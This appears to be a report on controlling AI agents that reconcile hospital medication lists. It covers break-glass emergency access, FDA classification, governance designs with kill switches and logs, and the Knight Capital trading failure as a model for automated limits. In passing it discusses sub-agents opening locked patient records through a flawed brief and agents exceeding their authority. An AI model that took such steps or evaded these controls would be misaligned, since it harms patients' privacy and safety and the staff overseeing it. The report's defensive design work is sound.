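The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule are not yet law. HHS had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. The government's regulatory agenda now classes the revision as a "long-term action" with a target of July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are not firm, but takes the new one as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least some of the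 changes.

Under the proposal, a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and organisations would then have 180 days to comply. Even if HHS meets its target, hospitals would not have to comply until about February or March 2028. HHS maintains that most existing obligations wouldn't change substantially, because the revision mainly spells out what the current rule already implies. A hospital buying an agent system now could reasonably ask for separate software identities and real-time logs, which would also help it meet its current duties.

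### How emergency access works

HIPAA requires an emergency access procedure but leaves the design to the hospital. The requirement itself contains no time limit, no limit on the number of patients and no duty to give a reason. In practice, hospitals often use a procedure called break-glass, after the glass over a fire alarm. Suppose a doctor is treating an unconscious patient who belongs to another department:

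1. **Request.** The record system refuses ordinary access because the doctor isn't assigned to the patient. The doctor selects emergency access.
2. **Stated reason.** The doctor chooses a reason from a menu or types one.
3. **Temporary grant.** The system opens that patient's record for a limited time.
4. **Log.** The system records the doctor's name, the patient, the reason, the time and what the doctor opened.
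5. **Later review.** A privacy officer checks whether the doctor had a genuine need, and the hospital can discipline someone who didn't.

The system doesn't test whether the emergency is real before it opens the record, because a wrong refusal could kill someone. It relies on the later review to catch and deter misuse.

The hospital's backlog is urgent but probably doesn't justify emergency access. The emergency was the outage, when staff couldn't open the records and used paper. By the time the agents start, the record system is working and the hospital has a list of 400 patients, so it can issue ordinary access grants for all of them. Emergency access is relevant only for exceptions, such as a patient whose record is locked because they work at the hospital.

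### What happens when exceptions become routine

Studies of access logs suggest that staff can come to rely on emergency access for everyday work. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its normal access rules. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The logs were too large to audit for misuse, and many entries gave a preset or uninformative reason.

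The useful reasons showed what staff had needed. This gave the hospital a starting point for meeting those needs through ordinary permissions, which would be a better remedy than more auditing. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, similarly concludes that access rules should adapt to how care proceeds, because care is often unpredictable.

Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, who studied logs of access overrides in 2013, say that users of electronic records frequently get around security rules to do their daily work. These studies are more than a decade old, and record systems have changed, so they don't show how often staff at a US hospital override access controls today or how often anyone reviews the overrides. But the weakness they describe would get worse with agents, because a program can make requests much faster than a doctor.

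Suppose the hospital's staff use emergency access 20 times on an ordinary night, and a privacy officer needs five minutes to review each case, or an hour and 40 minutes in total. If the agents also use it for all 400 patients, the officer has 420 cases and 35 hours of work. A nurse's improper lookup of a neighbour's record would then be one case in 420 instead of one in 20.

The stated reason would also lose its value. All 400 entries would probably read "reconciliation after outage", and a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any request. The officer could save time by reviewing the entries as one event, but then nobody would check whether each record needed to be opened.

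### Should agents be able to break the glass?

Part of the case for barring agents from emergency access is that they can't be deterred from misusing it in the way doctors can. A doctor who opens a record without good reason can lose their job, and this threat prevents much of the misuse when reviews are rare. Emergency access also breaks the narrowing rule for permissions, because a sub-agent could use it to obtain a record that its parent can't open.

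An error in the brief could do much more damage because all 20 sub-agents share it. If the brief includes the instruction "use emergency access whenever a record is locked", they may all follow it. They would then open the locked records of hospital employees, and perhaps of a patient hiding from a violent partner. Deleting a draft later would not undo the disclosure.

There are also reasons to let agents use emergency access. A sub-agent might find at 3 a.m. that a patient is due penicillin and that the paper chart mentions an allergy, with the details in a locked record. If both pharmacists are busy, waiting for one could endanger the patient. A ban could also lead the hospital to give its agents broad permanent permissions to avoid interruptions, which would expose more records than a few logged exceptions would.

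An agent's emergency access may be easier to review than a doctor's. The hospital can keep the full transcript, make the access read-only, and have software check that the sub-agent opened only the allergy entry.

The hospital should probably let agents request emergency access but not invoke it. Agents in this run only write drafts, so a person has to act on what a sub-agent learns about an allergy before it can protect the patient. That person might as well be the one who opens the record. In the penicillin case, the sub-agent should alert the patient's nurse, who can hold the dose and use emergency access if necessary. The alert has to reach the ward immediately because a note in the final report would arrive too late.

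A person should approve the request for each patient separately. At 30 seconds each, five requests take two and a half minutes, while all 400 would take three hours and 20 minutes. A queue that long would mean the ordinary grants were wrong, and the hospital should then stop the run and correct them. This conclusion is less certain for a system that acts without waiting for a person, such as one that adjusts an infusion pump, because a delay there could directly cause harm.

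### Medical device or administrative software

The HIPAA duties apply whether or not the agents count as a medical device. If they do, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also regulate them, and may require evidence that they are safe and effective before anyone sells them.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. Software for administrative support, such as billing and scheduling, is generally outside the definition. So is software that stores, transfers or displays patient records, within certain conditions, if its purpose is not to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Software that supports decisions about treatment has to meet four conditions to stay outside:

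- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

The hospital's run combines several functions that could fall on different sides of the line.

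| Function | Probable status |
| --- | --- |
| Assigning lists and counting results | Administrative software |
| Showing the old list beside the scanned chart | Record display, outside the definition |
| Drafting a change and showing the pharmacist its source | Decision support, outside the definition if it meets all four conditions |
| Changing a live medication list without review | Probably a device function |

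In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took the view that software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exclusion, partly because a clinician may not have time to check the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. That may help a product that proposes one corrected list, but independent review is still needed, and it is hard to claim when a pharmacist has 36 seconds per list.

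The classification depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do, so one night of rushed use wouldn't necessarily turn an administrative product into a medical device. But a vendor that advertised 400 reconciled lists before morning rounds, with one pharmacist to approve them, would weaken its argument that the pharmacist doesn't have to rely on the agents.

### Hospital designs for governed agents

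Several designs published in 2026 would put a hospital's agents under central control. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) has the most detailed evaluation. Its design starts with a register that gives every agent an identity, a permitted scope and an accountable owner. Other layers settle conflicts between agents, restrict which patient information each can retrieve, check actions against policy, and retire agents that are no longer needed.

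The policy layer is the most relevant to the 400 lists. It includes a kill switch and can block an unauthorised clinical action, such as changing a drug without human oversight, or escalate it to a person. For each tool call, the log should contain the decision and the version of the policy that produced it. Every agent has an expiry date, after which the system revokes its credentials and keeps its decision logs. When agents conflict, clinical safety takes priority, so an agent planning discharges can't override one that has raised an unresolved medication risk.

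Prakash and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They modelled six months in three hypothetical hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds, under four levels of governance, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The full design reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. But they chose the inputs, including the rate of each kind of failure and a 78–92% chance that the full design would detect it. The simulation therefore mostly shows how much incidents would fall if the design worked about as well as they assumed. Varying the failure rates barely changed the result, but that offers little reassurance if the assumed detection rates are wrong.

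Even the simulated results are not good enough for the overnight run. In the medium-sized hospital, the design took an average of 3.1 days to revoke an agent's credentials and logged 86.5% of tool calls, much better than the 15.5 days and 54.9% under a general risk framework. But a sub-agent that runs for an hour would finish long before anyone revoked its credentials, and about one call in seven would not be logged. The largest simulated hospital also started with only 22 agents, about as many as the parent starts in one night.

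In the simulation by Prakash and colleagues, the central control system has a 0.5% chance each month of a failure that reduces its ability to detect problems by 70%. The hospital in the example has just had an outage, so its controls are probably much more likely to be impaired than on an ordinary night. Staff should confirm that the policy checks and the log are working before they start the run.

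The other main designs come from Instil-IT, an Indian company whose executives wrote both papers. In *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026) describe a hospital platform that encodes legal requirements as software rules and logs compliance with them. They ran a prototype on a synthetic hospital dataset and reported simulated time savings.

Their follow-up, *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026), deals more directly with delegation. It sorts agents into four tiers, from low risk to safety-critical. In safety-critical work, agents may only assist, and a person must review what they propose. The design requires a log from which investigators can reconstruct every tool call, data access and message between agents. It also keeps critical components off the public internet. An agent that reconciles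 medication lists would presumably belong in one of the top two tiers, which would limit it to drafts.

Dhar and colleagues tested this version on synthetic patient data and in what they call a controlled pilot deployment. They have a commercial interest in the result, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test. The simulation and synthetic records cannot show how well agents would perform with illegible charts, tired staff and a deadline.

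Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, call for a higher standard for clinical AI, with independent tests, studies that follow patients forward in time, and monitoring after introduction. They also argue that researchers should evaluate the whole system, including its tools and users, not just the model. A hospital could begin with a trial on an ordinary night, with agents drafting lists that pharmacists were reconciling anyway. Nobody would act on the agents' drafts until they had been compared with the pharmacists' lists.

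### Whether patients have come to harm

The research on hospital agents doesn't establish whether agents started by other agents have injured patients. Prakash and colleagues had no real data on the type of system they propose, and they assumed the failure rates they used. Xie and colleagues reviewed articles on ethics and responsibility from three academic databases. They did not search hospital incident reports, regulators' files or court records, where an injury would be more likely to appear first.

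A lack of published cases would also be weak evidence of safety. A wrong dose looks the same in a patient's record whether a doctor or a sub-agent entered it. If the log contains only a pharmacist's name, the hospital might record any resulting injury as an ordinary medication error.

Xie and colleagues describe two remedies from the literature for errors that are hard to trace through several agents: tamper-resistant logs and human-readable records of the messages between agents. Hospitals could also ask on their incident forms whether software had drafted or changed the order. Staff could answer reliably only if the patient's record showed this, so each list should keep a permanent mark on any change an agent proposed, even after a pharmacist approves it.

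## Limits on automated orders in finance

US stock-market rules come closer than US health-care rules to capping how much a program may do. The health-care rules control who may open a patient's record, but not how many records a program may change in an hour. Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it hadn't connected its limits to the software that sent its orders. A $2 million limit that Knight had already set could have stopped the trading within seconds. A hospital can copy how such a limit works, but it has to count something other than dollars because it can't measure harm to patients that way.

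### Parent and child orders

A customer who wants 10,000 shares may not find them all on one exchange. The broker's software treats the request as a parent order and sends out smaller child orders, perhaps for 3,000 shares on one exchange and 2,000 on another, until it has bought the full amount. It has to count the shares bought so far, or it will keep buying after it reaches 10,000.

This resembles a parent agent dividing 400 medication lists among 20 sub-agents. One instruction produces many actions, faster than a person can follow, and a fault where the work is divided can affect all of them. But a child order is only a message containing a stock, a price and a number of shares, so it can't misinterpret instructions or start further orders. Knight's software followed fixed rules without interpreting instructions, so its failure provides good evidence about speed and missing limits but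 little evidence about a language model's judgement.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code went into SMARS, the router that split parent orders into child orders. Knight intended it to replace Power Peg, an old function that it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Knight reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on, so "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code but Power Peg on a server without it.

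Power Peg had counted the shares bought and stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier step in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send child orders without stopping.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing in stages probably didn't reveal the mistake, because the programme that used the flag hadn't started.

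At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but this information didn't reach the router.

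Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 per parent order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

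The failed fix shows that it can be risky to return a system to an earlier version, an ability the joint guidance of May 2026 recommends having. Knight's servers had run safely with the old code a week earlier, but the incoming orders had since changed. A hospital could make the same mistake if its wards adopted a new chart abbreviation, the agents misread it, and staff restored last month's instructions, which didn't mention the abbreviation. It would be safer to block the agents' changes first and then look for the cause. The SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

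### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They have four main duties:

- **Total exposure.** The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit.
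- **Erroneous orders.** It must block orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- **Control.** It must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so that a customer can't loosen them.
- **Review.** It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

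The control duty has a narrow exception. According to a National Law Review summary of SEC staff guidance, a broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better able to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The hospital equivalent would be to keep the limits in the record system, where neither the parent agent nor its vendor could raise them during a run.

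Knight's case shows that such a rule isn't enough. It was already in force, and Knight's staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm complied. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data from a weekend drill to quote real prices, and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

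Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason to prevent the failure than the fine did.

### Which check would have stopped the trading

Several checks could have prevented the loss or kept it small, some of them before the market opened.

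| Check | When it could have worked | Why it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second technician compares all eight servers | Before 1 August | Knight didn't require it |
| Staff treat the e-mails as alerts | From 8.01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened | Staff didn't act on them |
| Software compares child orders with their parent order | At the first surplus child order | The router had no such check |
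| Software stops orders when an account passes its $2 million limit | Within about a second, at the average rate of trading | Knight hadn't linked the limit to the router |
| Software rejects prices more than 9.5% from the market price | Not for these orders | The check didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening |

The estimate of one second is based on the size of the final positions. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales added up to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million per second. If stopping the router had taken another ten seconds, the positions would have reached about $27 million, and Knight would have lost less than $2 million at the same rate of loss. The true pace was probably uneven, but even a tenfold error in the estimate would leave the loss far below $460 million.

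The $2 million limit applied to an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled order. The surplus trades went into this account, and senior staff noticed them piling up when the market opened. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff also couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from, information that an automatic stop would not have needed.

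Checking child orders against their parent order would have been more precise, because it catches the first extra share, however little money is involved. In the hospital, grants limited to named patients and request keys would work similarly.

These checks are easy to choose with hindsight. A $2 million limit might also have stopped trading on busy mornings when nothing was wrong, so a firm would have to test it on past trading days before applying it to live orders.

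### What financial regulators say about AI agents

Financial regulators have mostly told firms that existing rules cover AI agents. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes its rules as technologically neutral. Orders from a broker's AI agent therefore face the same limits as orders from Knight's router, and the broker can enforce those limits without predicting what the agent will do.

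FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, was its first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* chapter warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to put a person in the process, and how to record and restrict what the agent does, but it leaves the details to each firm.

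In January 2026, FINRA followed this with observations from its conversations with brokers. Ruppert's post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among the types firms are beginning to explore, but it creates no new requirements. In October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI", as IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reported. He added that having accountable people would matter even more with agents.

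Similarly, SEC examiners will check in the 2027 fiscal year whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. The SEC (2026) announcement lists "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI, as an area of focus but doesn't list agents separately.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in late November. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent. Firms must also show that they understand the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's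 *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Knight's monitoring screen probably would not have met that standard, because it fell behind when trading was heaviest.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 UK firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. If a hospital found a wrong rule in a test batch, that near-miss would be worth reporting because other hospitals may be using the same brief.

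The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has addressed human approval most directly, though its guidance isn't binding. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called for human approval of high-risk actions such as transactions above a certain value, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear risk-based triggers for approval. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans", according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

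An approval trigger based on the value of single trades would not have stopped Knight. The average trade was for about 100 shares. If nearly all the trades in each stock went in the same direction, it was worth roughly $1,700, far too little to need approval. Approval triggers therefore have to apply to running totals as well. The same is true in a hospital, where each of 400 wrong drafts may look too minor to send to a pharmacist.

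### Limits without a common unit

Hard limits work well for money because software can add up the value of trades in 154 different stocks without judging whether any of them was wise. The firm's capital also gives it a basis for setting the limit, since it can work out how much it can afford to lose.

The firm still has to choose how to add up its trades. Knight's unwanted purchases exceeded its unwanted sales by only $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have counted about a twentieth of the $6.65 billion combined total. Letting errors cancel out in this way would be worse in medicine. If one patient gets twice the right dose of a drug and another gets half, the average change may be close to zero, but both patients could be harmed.

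Harm to patients has no comparable unit. Leaving out a vitamin tablet and multiplying an insulin dose by ten each count as one wrong entry. The hospital could give each drug a danger score, much as Muruaga's design does for the resources an agent can use. But if insulin scores 50 and a vitamin scores 1, the software would treat 50 vitamin errors as equal to one insulin error, and few pharmacists would agree. Such scores can help the hospital decide which drafts to review first, but they don't give it a reasonable limit on total harm.

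The hospital can instead limit things that software can count. The numbers below are illustrations.

| What software counts | Example of a limit | What it would catch | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients whose lists change | Pause after 150 | A rule that alters nearly every list | A dangerous error on a few lists |
| Entries deleted | Pause after 100 | A rule that deletes drugs by mistake | Wrong doses |
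| Changes to high-risk drugs | A pharmacist approves each one | A tenfold insulin dose | Harm from a drug that isn't classed as high-risk |
| Size of a dose change | Hold any dose that more than doubles or falls by more than half | 5 mg becoming 50 mg | The wrong drug at a normal dose |

In the earlier example, a wrong rule deletes any drug missing from the paper chart. If each patient takes eight drugs and five weren't due overnight, the rule deletes five entries per list, or 2,000 in the whole batch. A limit of 100 deletions would pause the run after 20 lists. Twenty agents, each taking three minutes per list, would reach that point in about three minutes. If a normal run deletes about 60 entries, it would seldom reach the limit.

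Suppose a different fault multiplies the insulin dose by ten for 12 patients. The fault deletes nothing and changes only 12 lists, so it doesn't trigger the first two limits. A limit of three insulin changes would stop the run early, but it would also stop a normal run in which ten patients needed their insulin corrected. It is better to hold each insulin draft until a pharmacist approves it and let the other drafts continue. For high-risk drugs, the FSB's approval triggers are therefore a more useful model than the fixed limits that Rule 15c3-5 requires.

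Upper limits also can't detect something that an agent fails to do. A cap is designed to catch an excess, such as the orders Knight's router sent, but a sub-agent that overlooks a missed dose makes no change, and the patient may go without the drug. The hospital therefore also needs a lower bound on the number of changes. If about a quarter of lists usually need correcting, the chance that 20 lists would all need no changes is only about 0.3%, so a pharmacist should check some of the lists if a sub-agent returns all 20 unchanged.

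A broker that sets its limits too high mostly risks its own money, although Knight's trades also affected the prices other investors paid. In a hospital, a limit that is too loose can harm patients, but it benefits the staff who must finish before rounds. The pharmacists should therefore set the limits before the run, and raising one during the night should require a pharmacist's approval.
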